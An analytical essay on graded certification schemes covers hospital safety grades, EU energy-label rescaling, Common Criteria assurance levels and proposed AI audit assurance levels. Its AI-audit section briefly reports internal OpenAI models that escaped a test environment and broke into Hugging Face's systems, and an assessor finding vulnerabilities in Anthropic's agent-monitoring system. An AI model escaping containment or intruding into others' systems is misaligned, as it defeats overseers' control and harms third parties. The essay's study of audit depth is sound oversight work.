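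Leapfrog now rarely gives hospitals the bottom two of its five grades. *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026, 900 hospitals got an A, 774 a B and 655 a C, but only 35 got a D and three an F. Another 447 had no grade. Among graded hospitals, 38% have an A and fewer than 2% are below C. The typical graded hospital looks better because others have left the graded group. Leapfrog hasn't lowered its cutoffs, so no particular hospital's grade has been inflated.

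The new policy also lets a hospital that expects a D go ungraded by skipping two annual surveys. If many do so, Ds and Fs will become even rarer, and patients will have to decide for themselves what a missing grade means. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, told Healthcare Brew that the group is working on a method that would let it grade these hospitals again.

In June 2026 Middlebrooks rejected Leapfrog's challenge to his ruling and told the hospitals to wait until the appeals were over before asking again for $10.5 million in legal fees, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026). The main appeal is before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where Leapfrog argues that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment (Mayer, 2026, *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals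 over safety grades*). In November, with the appeal pending, Florida's attorney general separately sued Leapfrog and Binder in state court. The state alleges that Leapfrog misled consumers by giving hospitals that declined the survey the lowest possible scores without any data to support them (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*).

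## Energy labels: a top grade that filled up

The lowest grades on the European Union's energy label emptied because appliances got better and regulators banned the worst ones, whereas Leapfrog's emptied because many hospitals dropped off the scale. The label's top grades filled up at the same time. The EU responded first by adding grades above the old top one and then by rescaling, which means resetting the cutoffs so that the same appliance earns a lower grade.

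### From A to A+++ and back

The label is compulsory, so manufacturers can't hide a poor grade. They test their own products by standard methods, and national authorities check some of the results. A refrigerator's grade depends on how its yearly electricity use compares with that of a reference model of similar volume and type. A large refrigerator with a good grade may therefore use more electricity than a small one with a poor grade. The label also gives the yearly use in kilowatt-hours.

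The first labels ran from A to G. They reached refrigerators in January 1995 and washing machines in April 1996, according to the International Energy Agency's *EU Energy Efficiency Labels* (2017). By 2003 many refrigerators had become too efficient for the scale, and the EU added A+ and A++ for them. Other products followed, and the discussion paper *Consumer survey on the new format of the European Energy Label* (2009) described the label as "a victim of its own success".

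The EU could keep A as the top grade and raise the cutoffs, or add grades beyond A. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, first proposed grades called A-20%, A-40% and A-60%, then replaced them with A+, A++ and A+++. *Revising EU energy label evolution or revolution* describes the final 2010 deal as a last-minute decision that drew criticism from consumer and environmental groups without satisfying industry.

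From late 2011 the refrigerator label still had seven grades, but they now ran from A+++ down to D. The EU was also tightening its minimum efficiency standards. After 2014, no refrigerator below A+ could legally go on sale (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021, *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*). The label still showed A, B, C and D, so shoppers would naturally take A+ for a good grade when it was the worst available.

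In 2017 the EU decided to return to the older A to G scale. The European Commission (2019) argued that consumers understood it better and that it would leave room at the top for more efficient models. The new labels appeared in shops in March 2021 on refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions, and on lamps that September.

The crowding at the top came mostly from real improvements in the appliances, not from rating inflation. The European Commission's *Washing machines* reports that the average washing machine sold in 1990 used 350 kilowatt-hours a year and the average one sold in 2020 used 96, and estimates that the 2020 figure would have been 159 without regulation. Unlike bond issuers, manufacturers did not pay a certifier for their grades. Even when measurement is accurate and no fee biases the grades, a fixed scale eventually stops distinguishing between products if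 they keep improving.

### Seven grades with three in use

According to the Commission's figures, about two thirds of the refrigerators and washing machines sold in 2006 were rated A. In 2017, more than 90% were rated A+, A++ or A+++.

*The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions* (Böning, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) followed refrigerator and freezer models at online retailers before and after the 2021 label change. Of the 1,059 models on sale before the change, 30% were rated A+, 53% A++ and 18% A+++. Of the 1,117 on sale afterwards, 6% were rated G, 46% F, 34% E and 12% D. Only 34 models, or 3%, were rated A, B or C.

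Refrigerators have been slow to return to the top classes. Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven (2025), in *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, studied sales up to December 2022 and left out classes A and B because so few models had reached them. Washing machines have improved much faster. Class A models are now common enough that manufacturers advertise some as using 20% or 40% less energy than class A requires. These claims recreate the grades the Commission withdrew before 2010.

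Splitting A into A, A+, A++ and A+++ should in principle tell a careful reader more than a single A does. But four of the EU's seven grades covered refrigerators that nobody could buy, which left only three for the models on sale. If quality is spread evenly, three equal tiers remove 89% of the variance in quality, while seven remove 98%. The top grade was also A for some products and A+++ for others, so a shopper who saw an A had to know that product's scale to tell whether a better grade existed.

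The 2021 scale was only modestly better at separating products, though. Two models picked at random from Böning and colleagues' list would have had the same grade 40% of the time under the old scale and 34% of the time under the new one. Most models in the big A++ class had moved to E or F, which together now held 80% of the models. Because the EU had deliberately left the top of the scale nearly empty, most models again fell into a few grades. Most of the benefit would have to come from how shoppers interpreted the letters.

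### How shoppers read the plus signs

In *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) tested the plus signs before they came into general use. They asked German consumers to choose between televisions that differed in brand, price, technology and energy grade, and collected 2,244 choices. One group saw grades from A to G and the other saw A+++ to D.

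The letters made a large difference. According to *New European Union Energy Label Slows Down Sales of Energy-Saving Appliances*, a press release from ZEW, the research institute that coordinated the project, people in the first group would pay €133 more for an A than for a B. Those in the second would pay only €49 more for an A+++ than for an A++. The energy grade counted for more than ten percentage points less in the second group's decisions, and price counted for more than eight points more.

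However, the groups were small, with 90 and 97 people, the second group saw an unfamiliar label, and nobody was spending real money. Faure and colleagues addressed the first two problems by surveying 1,099 Germans in 2018, when the plus signs were familiar. They randomly assigned people to see three types of refrigerator labelled A+, A++ and A+++, or G, E and B, or with both grades. Each person then made six choices between two refrigerators that also differed in size, price, warranty and customer ratings.

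Everyone saw the same three levels of efficiency, so the new letters gave no extra information about which refrigerator was better. Yet people who saw only the old label would pay €331 more for the best level than for the worst, while those who saw only the new label would pay €564 more. The premium for the middle level was about €116 with either label. Faure and colleagues predicted that, at typical market prices, the new label would raise the best level's share of purchases from 37% to 53%.

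This resembles the hiring experiment by Pu and colleagues, in which managers thought better of candidates with As than of equivalent candidates with Bs. In the refrigerator experiment, the distance between the grades probably mattered too, since B and G are five steps apart while A+++ and A+ are two. All three old grades were also green, but the new label showed the worst refrigerators in red.

A larger premium can be further from what the buyer will actually save. Doganoglu and colleagues estimate that an A+++ refrigerator in Germany saves about €362 of electricity over 15 years compared with an A+. The €331 premium under the old label was close to that, while €564 is well above it. The comparison is rough, because people often exaggerate in surveys what they would pay, and some may want to pay extra to help the climate. But a regulator that wants to increase sales of efficient appliances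 may choose different letters from one that wants buyers to estimate their savings correctly.

### What changed in the shops

The effect on actual sales was much smaller. Böning and colleagues compared purchases at nine online retailers in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy in the six months before and after the changeover. The share of F and G models fell by about ten percentage points. The shares of the better classes rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. The study had no unaffected group of shoppers for comparison, and the pandemic was changing what people bought online at the time.

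Doganoglu and colleagues had broader data, covering most refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022. Between March 2021 and December 2022, the average electricity use of the refrigerators people bought fell by 3.3% to 4.2%, after allowing for changes in size and features. They don't credit the whole fall to the label. To isolate its effect on buyers, they estimated how shoppers respond to price and running costs and simulated the new grades on the refrigerators on sale in February 2021, a month before the change. In the simulation, average electricity use fell by 0.7% in France and 2.2% in Germany, with Belgium and Poland in between.

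Their estimates suggest why the gain was modest. Before the change, Belgian buyers gave a euro of future electricity costs the same weight as 34 cents of purchase price, and afterwards the same weight as 47 cents. The figure rose from 38 to 42 cents in France and from 55 to 60 in Germany, but fell from 82 to 79 in Poland. Electricity prices were also rising, especially in Belgium, which may have made buyers more attentive regardless of the labels.

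A simulated ban on F and G refrigerators cut electricity use far more than the new label did. When the model replaced them with E refrigerators, electricity use fell by between 9.6% in Germany and 15.5% in France, though prices rose by 6% to 9%. Similarly, the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) estimates that minimum standards and labels together saved the average household about €317 in 2024, and attributes only 27% of that to labels. A safety certifier should probably also expect a minimum standard to have more effect than a clearer grade, because the standard applies to every product at the bottom of the market and the grade influences only some buyers.

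The simulation held the range of refrigerators fixed, so it couldn't show whether the new grades would lead manufacturers to build better ones. The main purpose of the EU's rescaling rule is to get manufacturers to do this.

### An empty class and two triggers

Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) requires the Commission to leave room at the top when it introduces or rescales a label. It must set the cutoffs so that it expects no product to be in class A at the start and at least ten years to pass before most models reach A. If the technology is likely to develop faster than usual, it must expect both A and B to be empty at the start.

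The Commission must later review the label if it expects further technical progress and estimates that 30% of units sold in the EU are in class A, or that 50% are in A and B combined. The European Parliament's *Review of the Energy Efficiency Labelling Directive 2010/30/EU* records that Parliament wanted the first figure to be 25%. If a label hasn't met either condition within eight years, the Commission must find out what has held products back.

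Readers lose little information to an empty class if the other cutoffs are well placed. If quality is spread evenly, seven equal tiers remove 98% of the variance. Leaving one of the seven empty lowers that to 97%, and leaving two empty lowers it to 96%. In return, the label can last about ten years, and the best manufacturers have a grade to aim for.

If a condition is met, the Commission must conduct a review and present it within 36 months, but it can then decide against new cutoffs. Rescaling is also slow. The labels the EU revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication, and shoppers didn't see them for another two years. If class A held 30% of sales when the next review began and gained five percentage points a year, it would hold at least 60% by the time shoppers saw new labels.

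The shares are hard to measure. The EU's public product registry held about two million models in 2026, but manufacturers don't have to report how many of each they sell, so the Commission usually needs other data to estimate whether a label has reached 30%. A certifier that plans to rescale when its top grade fills up should therefore decide in advance whether to count products, sales or users, and require the figures it needs.

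Even the first round of rescaling is unfinished. The deadline for most products was August 2023, but the Commission was still preparing new labels for ovens and air conditioners in June 2026. Some appliances therefore still have grades with plus signs, years after those grades disappeared from refrigerator labels.

The regulation also requires governments that subsidize efficient appliances to aim the subsidies at the two highest classes with a significant number of products in them, or at higher classes that the EU has specified. The qualifying grade can therefore change as the market changes. The threshold for Medicare's bonus, by contrast, stayed at four stars as more plans reached it.

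### Objections and the cost of confusion

Many manufacturers had preferred to add grades above A in 2009, because raising the cutoffs would take an A away from products that had earned it. They had some reason to complain, since a refrigerator rated A+++ in February 2021 could be rated anywhere from B to F in March without any change to the machine. The new label also used a different test and formula, so no simple table could convert an old grade into a new one.

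The objection was stronger for heating products. Efficient gas and oil boilers could earn at most an A, since the EU reserved A+ and above for renewable technologies, which often cost much more. Rescaling would have lowered the grades of the best boilers, even though switching to one could still save a lot of energy. The EU gave these products a later timetable, with a final deadline in 2030.

Changing the labels also made extra work for manufacturers and retailers. For four months before the changeover, manufacturers generally had to supply both the old and the new label with each appliance. Retailers then had 14 working days to replace the labels on display. Lighting companies complained about relabelling lamps already in transit or on the market. But in a Commission survey, 63% of retailers said the process had been easy or very easy.

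Confusion among shoppers may be a bigger problem. In Faure and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both labels together valued the best refrigerator no more than those who saw only the old label. The whole €233 gain disappeared, possibly because people ignored information that seemed inconsistent. Faure and colleagues recommend keeping any overlap as short as possible. In practice, the overlap lasted longer than the law intended. Böning and colleagues found from retailers' archived web pages that the new label took another 8 to 12 weeks to appear on about three quarters of models.

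The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in June, would allow a much longer overlap by letting shops sell products with the old label for 12 months after a rescaling. This would save retailers and manufacturers some trouble, but the next rescaling will be more confusing than the last. In 2021 shoppers could usually recognise the old label by its plus sign. Next time both labels will run from A to G, so an old C could stand beside a new D that is just as efficient. The law requires the two designs to look different, but many shoppers will look only at the letter.

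### Why products stop at the cutoff

Cutoffs also affect what manufacturers build. The clearest evidence comes from Energy Star, a voluntary pass/fail label run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. A refrigerator passes if it uses at least a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum for its size and type. That percentage was 10% until 2004, 15% until April 2008, and 20% after that.

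*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) plotted the efficiency of full-size refrigerators on the US market from 2003 to 2010. Most models just met either the legal minimum or the Energy Star requirement, a pattern called bunching. Few exceeded the Energy Star requirement unless the agency had announced a stricter one, which it usually did a year ahead. Manufacturers then brought out models that met the new requirement, and soon after it took effect they dropped the models that had lost their certification.

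The same companies made both kinds of refrigerator, so the split wasn't between careful and careless manufacturers. Houde found that certified models sold for 1% to 6% more, and argues that companies used the label to separate customers who would pay for it from those who wouldn't. In *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (2018), Houde found that some buyers studied the exact running costs on the compulsory label, some relied on Energy Star, and many ignored both. Buyers who relied on Energy Star would pay more for the certification than they were likely to save on energy. In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, Houde warns that a coarse label can crowd out very high-quality products, since a manufacturer that goes well beyond the requirement gets the same label as one that barely meets it.

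The width of the tiers affects how much a manufacturer improves its product. Suppose a product has a quality of 52, its manufacturer earns the midpoint of the product's tier, and raising quality by x points costs x²/40. If tiers are 25 points wide, the product is in the tier from 50 to 75 and the manufacturer earns 62.5. Raising quality to 75 costs 13.2 and increases earnings by 25, to 87.5, so the manufacturer makes the improvement. If tiers are 10 points wide, the manufacturer starts out earning 55. Reaching 60 adds 10 and costs 1.6, reaching 70 adds 20 and costs 8.1, and reaching 80 adds 30 and costs 19.6, so the manufacturer makes the most by stopping at 70.

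If the cost doubles to x²/20, reaching 75 on the wide scale would cost 26.5 to gain 25, so the product stays at 52. On the narrow scale, the manufacturer can still spend 3.2 to reach 60 and gain 10, but going on to 70 isn't worth the extra cost. The table also includes exact grading, where each extra point of quality earns one more point.

| Cost of raising quality by x | Tiers 25 wide | Tiers 10 wide | Exact score |
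|---|---|---|---|
| x²/40 | climbs to 75 | climbs to 70 | climbs to 72 |
| x²/20 | stays at 52 | climbs to 60 | climbs to 62 |

The best tier width depends on a product's starting score as well as the cost of improving it. At 52, wide tiers work best when improvement is cheap and narrow ones when it is expensive, but that may not hold for other scores. A product at 74 on the wide scale needs one more point to reach the next tier. At the higher cost, its maker stops there, whereas under exact grading the maker would have improved it by ten points.

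Averaged over many products, the differences cancel out. Let the cost be x²/c and the tiers w points wide, with w no larger than c. Passing one more cutoff always earns w. If that cutoff is d points above where the product started, and the product would otherwise stop at the cutoff before it, the extra cost is

[d² − (d − w)²]/c = (2dw − w²)/c.

This is less than w as long as d is below (c + w)/2, so each manufacturer climbs to the last cutoff within that distance. If products start evenly spread along a long scale, their climbs are evenly spread between (c − w)/2 and (c + w)/2. The average climb is c/2, which is also how far every product climbs under exact grading. That average is 20 points at the lower cost and 10 at the higher one, whatever the width of the tiers. It holds even for the wide tiers at the higher cost, where w exceeds c. In that case, about nine products in ten climb to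 the next cutoff and the rest don't move.

In this example, then, the width of the tiers affects which products improve but not the total improvement. Wide tiers are somewhat wasteful because some manufacturers must make large, expensive improvements to reach the next tier, while others need almost none. At the lower cost, manufacturers spend 13% more under 25-point tiers than under exact grading for the same average gain. Other cost curves would give other averages. Buyers may also notice that products cluster at the bottom of each tier and stop paying as if each product were at the midpoint. If they reduce what they pay by the same amount for every tier, the reward for moving up a tier stays the same.

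Coarse grades can motivate more effort than exact scores if people care about rank. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, studied students who want to place above their classmates. Suppose a strong student scores 90 with effort and 80 without, and a weak one scores 70 with effort and 60 without. With exact scores, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to work. If the teacher gives an A for 85 and above and a B for everything else, the strong student has to work to stay ahead. Dubey and Geanakoplos found that when abilities differ widely, the best scheme with fixed cutoffs is always coarse and awards fewer As than there are strong students. They also found that fixed cutoffs motivate students better than grading on a curve if students' scores are independent, which counts against grading safety relative to current models.

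*Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) identifies conditions under which a pass/fail rule works best when a producer chooses its quality knowing how the certifier will report it. Such a rule can lead a producer to meet a standard it would have fallen short of, but it can also hold back one that would have exceeded the standard, as Energy Star seems to have done. Which effect is larger depends on what quality producers would have chosen without the rule, which the certifier may not know when it sets the standard.

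Manufacturers are most likely to stop improving their products at the top of the scale. In the example, a manufacturer whose product has reached 75 on the wide scale has no higher tier to aim for, however cheap further improvement is. A manufacturer with an A+++ refrigerator was in the same position before 2021. An empty class A restores the incentive, but only if some manufacturers can afford to reach it. At the higher cost in the example, manufacturers would aim for an empty tier starting at 75 only if their products already scored above about 52.6. If the best product on the market scored 50, the tier would stay empty.

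The EU's expectation that most models will take ten years to reach class A is partly a guess about how fast manufacturers can improve. Washing machines may already have improved faster than the EU expected, while refrigerators were still far from class A at the end of 2022. The eight-year check on the refrigerator label is due in 2027, when the Commission will have to explain any shortfall.

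## Levels that grade the assessment: computer security and AI audits

Every refrigerator goes through the same standard energy test, so grades of B and F are based on equally thorough measurement. Computer security has no standard unit like the kilowatt-hour. An assessor who finds no way into a firewall may have examined a good firewall or stopped looking too soon, so buyers need to know how hard the assessor tried. The Common Criteria, an international standard in use since 1999 for assessing the security of computer products, therefore grades how thorough the assessment was.

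### Seven levels of scrutiny

A manufacturer writes down what its product protects against and under what conditions. A laboratory then checks those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL, indicates how deep the check goes. CC Users Forum's *What is an Evaluation Assurance Level?* defines it as a predefined set of assurance requirements. The official text, Common Criteria (2022), sets out seven levels, each building on the one below. The last column gives the number of products at each level on Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* in July 2025.

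| Level | What it adds | Products |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Checks against the product's specification and manuals, some independent tests, and a search for publicly known flaws | 21 |
| EAL2 | A basic design and test results from the developer, and attempted attacks that need little skill | 253 |
| EAL3 | Fuller testing, and checks on security where the developer works | 97 |
| EAL4 | A detailed design, source code, and somewhat harder attacks | 383 |
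| EAL5 | A more precise, well-structured design description, and attacks of moderate difficulty | 346 |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of the security policy, and attacks by highly skilled, well-equipped testers | 168 |
| EAL7 | A mathematical description of the design, with proofs that it matches the specification | 5 |

A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is more secure. The value of a certificate also depends on what the manufacturer claimed. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned EAL4, with one extra requirement, under assumptions that included well-managed users with no hostile intent. A buyer whose machines would be exposed to attackers on the internet learned little from the certificate.

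Deep assessments also miss serious flaws. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) points to several in products certified at high levels. One was ROCA, a weakness in how certain chips generated encryption keys, which let attackers work out a private key from the public one. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards had it. This doesn't show that the higher levels are useless, because they are most common for smart cards, which hold valuable secrets and attract skilled researchers. Their flaws are therefore more likely to come to light than those in an obscure product at EAL2. A fair comparison would need similar products that had received similar attention from attackers.

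### Three busy levels and many plus signs

Of the 1,794 products on the list, 1,273 have an EAL. Of those, 77% are at EAL2, EAL4 or EAL5, only 8% are at EAL3, and 2% are at EAL1 or EAL7.

International recognition probably explains much of this. Under the agreement described in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, member countries accept one another's certificates up to EAL2. They accept assurance requirements up to EAL4 only when the product meets a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that an international group has written for one type of product. Other certificates at EAL3 or above count abroad as EAL2. A manufacturer whose product has no such profile therefore pays for extra scrutiny at EAL3 but gets little credit for it in most foreign markets.

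The upper cluster comes mainly from chips and smart cards, which make up 39% of the whole list. Banks and passport offices want evidence that a thief with a stolen card and good equipment can't extract its secrets. France, Germany and the Netherlands issued 500 of the 519 certificates at EAL5 or above.

Seven levels were also too few in one respect. Nearly nine in ten products with an EAL have a plus sign after it, as in EAL4+, meaning the assessment met at least one requirement beyond the standard package. An added requirement may be small, such as a procedure for handling reported flaws, or large, such as testing against the much harder attacks normally reserved for EAL6. Two products at EAL4+ can therefore have faced very different tests. The levels combine design review, testing, factory security and simulated attacks into one scale, but manufacturers and buyers evidently want other combinations,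 and a reader has to open the certificate to find out which one a product received.

### Why the United States dropped the levels

In January 2009 the US certification scheme still listed levels for products under assessment, as CCEVS's *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation* shows. None of the 186 US products on the July 2025 list has a level, and each instead meets a protection profile for its type of product. Canada and Japan have largely moved the same way, with no level for 73% of Canada's listed products and 66% of Japan's.

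American officials objected that the levels were too generic. The same instructions covered firewalls and databases, so laboratories could interpret them differently, and manufacturers were largely free to choose their own claims. Much of the work was document review, and an evaluation could take so long that a newer version of the product was on sale before the certificate arrived. A profile instead lists the functions that every product of a given type must have and the tests the laboratory must run. Two laboratories should then reach the same result, and a buyer can compare two certified firewalls without working out what each manufacturer claimed.

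Pass/fail suits the main readers of US certificates. An agency buying equipment for national security systems generally has to choose from products that meet an approved profile, so it needs only one cutoff. The agency still relies on a judgment about how deep the assessment should go, but the people who write the profile make it once for the whole product type.

Defenders of the levels, who are most influential in the European smart-card business, reply that a fixed list of tests suits ordinary products better than high-value targets. Attack methods improve every year, and a laboratory has to use its own judgment to find weaknesses that the profile's writers didn't foresee. Levels also give the maker of a new kind of product something to aim for before a profile exists. Both arguments seem right for chips. The two systems can coexist, because a profile may require a particular EAL, as CC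 Users Forum notes, and smart-card profiles commonly do. The EU's new certification scheme, which uses the Common Criteria, has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend mainly on how capable an attacker the laboratory simulates.

It is harder to tell whether profiles are still becoming more common, because profile certificates apparently leave the list sooner than others. CCLab, a testing laboratory, counted 149 products certified in 2021 to a profile with no level, but only 66 certificates without a level from that year remained on the list by July 2025. The list may therefore overstate the growth in their share, which is 22% of the certificates from 2021 and 37% of those from 2024. The list had 148 certificates without a level from 2024, which suggests that their number has changed little since 2021, though some from 2024 may also have left the list by July 2025.

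### Singapore's label for household devices

Few consumers ever see an EAL. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020 to inform people buying cameras, routers and other connected devices, and gave it four levels:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The manufacturer declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as no shared default password and a way to update the software |
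| 2 | The manufacturer also declares that it followed secure design practices, such as assessing likely threats |
| 3 | An approved laboratory also scans the device's software for known weaknesses |
| 4 | The laboratory also tries to break into the device |

These levels mix requirements for the product with requirements for the assessment. Level 2 requires the manufacturer to promise more than level 1 does, while level 3 requires an independent laboratory to examine the device. The second step matters much more to a buyer who doubts the manufacturer, but a label with four evenly spaced levels makes the two steps look the same size.

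Shoppers will assume that a device with a higher level is more secure, and on average they may be right, since it has had to meet more requirements. But a well-made level 1 camera whose manufacturer didn't pay for laboratory tests can be as secure as a level 4 camera. Wi-Fi routers need at least level 1 to be sold in Singapore, and the three higher levels are voluntary for them. A label with two tiers, declared and laboratory-tested, would still show the largest difference in evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the laboratory had tried to attack the device.

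### Four levels for AI audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are closer to EALs than to Singapore's label. Each level describes how far an auditor can rely on direct evidence instead of the company's claims.

| Level | Duration | Access and scope | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment |
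| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the workings of one or more key systems, samples of training logs, safety and incident records, staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret systems, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
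| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The audit's scope widens along with access because an accurate audit of one system can give a false picture of the company. A developer's public chatbot may have good safeguards while an internal model has few safeguards and wider permissions. The public system can also change after the audit if the company loosens a filter or connects a new tool. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They also repeat a sample of the company's safety tests, which can reveal whether it published only favourable results.

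Higher levels also cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay.

Ruling out deception is much harder than finding mistakes, because an auditor can't inspect a system without knowing that it exists. One approach is to account for all of a company's computing power. Suppose a developer's chips can do 100 units of work in a month and its records explain 97. A secret training run could then have used at most 3 units. If a dangerous model takes 20 units to train, the auditor can rule out that the company secretly trained one that month. But a dishonest company could hide some of its chips, falsify the records, or label a secret run as routine work. AAL-4 therefore calls for hardware that can prove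 what it has been running, laboratory examination of sample chips for signs of tampering, several audit teams that the company doesn't select, and rewards for employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms-control treaty, and concede that no method gives an absolute guarantee.

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that this smaller group could be companies that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 might be practical in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy and early investment. The proposal therefore has four tiers, at most two of which were usable in its first year.

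### Audits since January 2026

AAL-1 mostly gave a name to existing practice. Fortune (2026) noted that it resembles the external evaluations AI labs already commissioned. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that his institute, AVERI, plans pilot audits but mainly wants to help others become auditors.

Much of the deeper work has come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating internal models that had escaped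 a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both visits and reports that the investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These assessments don't fully match any one AAL. The work at Anthropic took about as long as an AAL-1 audit, but it used live internal systems that an AAL-1 auditor wouldn't see, and it examined only part of one safeguard. Assessors who had to give such work a single level would probably need plus signs too.

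Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the depth of a review can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data as well. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

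Deep access gives readers good reason to trust an assessor, but it can leave them with less evidence to check for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the second review, lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

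Companies also disagree about what deep access means. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something similar in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), which is long enough for AAL-2. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

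The terms of Transluce's six-week pilot support that criticism. The nonprofit describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI decides which requests for more access to grant, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and a place to work.

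More audits are coming. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety requirements. They recommend going further, with continuous assessment inside companies and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### A light audit with one fault and a deep audit with four

As audits of different depths become more common, readers will want to compare their results. Suppose a light audit of company A finds one serious fault, a deep audit of company B finds four, and both companies fix every fault found. A grade based only on the number of faults found would rank A well above B.

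Suppose that companies like these have five serious faults on average, and that the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. Suppose also that a light audit has a 20% chance of detecting each fault and a deep audit has an 80% chance. Each audit then found exactly the expected number. Under a Poisson distribution, the number of faults an audit finds is independent of the number it misses, so A has 5 × 0.8 = 4 undetected faults on average and B has 5 × 0.2 = 1. The probability that none remain is about 2% for A and 37% for B.

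B should have fewer faults left than A, even though four faults suggest a careless company, which probably has more. Suppose half of all companies are careful and average two faults, while the other half are careless and average eight. Given the audit results, B is 68% likely to be careless and A is 55% likely. But after both companies fix the faults found, B has about 1.2 left on average and A has 4.2, because the deep audit caught most of B's faults. If neither company had fixed anything, each would have about 5.2. A reader therefore needs to know what the company fixed as well as what the auditor found.

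Giving credit for depth within a single grade creates a different problem. Suppose the findings score is 10 minus the number of serious faults, the depth score is 2 for a light audit and 8 for a deep one, and the grade is the average of the two. A gets 5.5 and B gets 7, which is the right order. But company C, whose deep audit found seven serious faults that remain unfixed, also gets 5.5. A reader can't tell whether a company with that grade has barely been examined or has seven known faults, and hospital stars have the same weakness.

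A two-part certificate would keep the depth of the assessment separate from its findings. For companies A and B, it could read:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **The assessment** | | |
| Assurance | Limited (AAL-1) | Moderate (AAL-2) |
| Scope | One chatbot | Two public systems and the main internal model |
| Time and access | Three weeks, through the chatbot's interface | Six months, with internal records and staff interviews |
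| Refused access and redactions | None requested, none made | One request refused; no effect on the conclusions |
| Not ruled out | Concealment; faults in other systems | Sophisticated fraud; faults in areas not sampled |
| **The findings** | | |
| Serious faults found | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed and retested | 1 | 4 |
| Valid until | The next major change to the chatbot | The next major change to a system in scope, or one year |

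Most of these entries require little of assessors beyond existing good practice. The open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it lapses. Agreeing on what counts as a serious fault is harder, because an auditor who reports one problem as three makes a company look worse without finding anything more.

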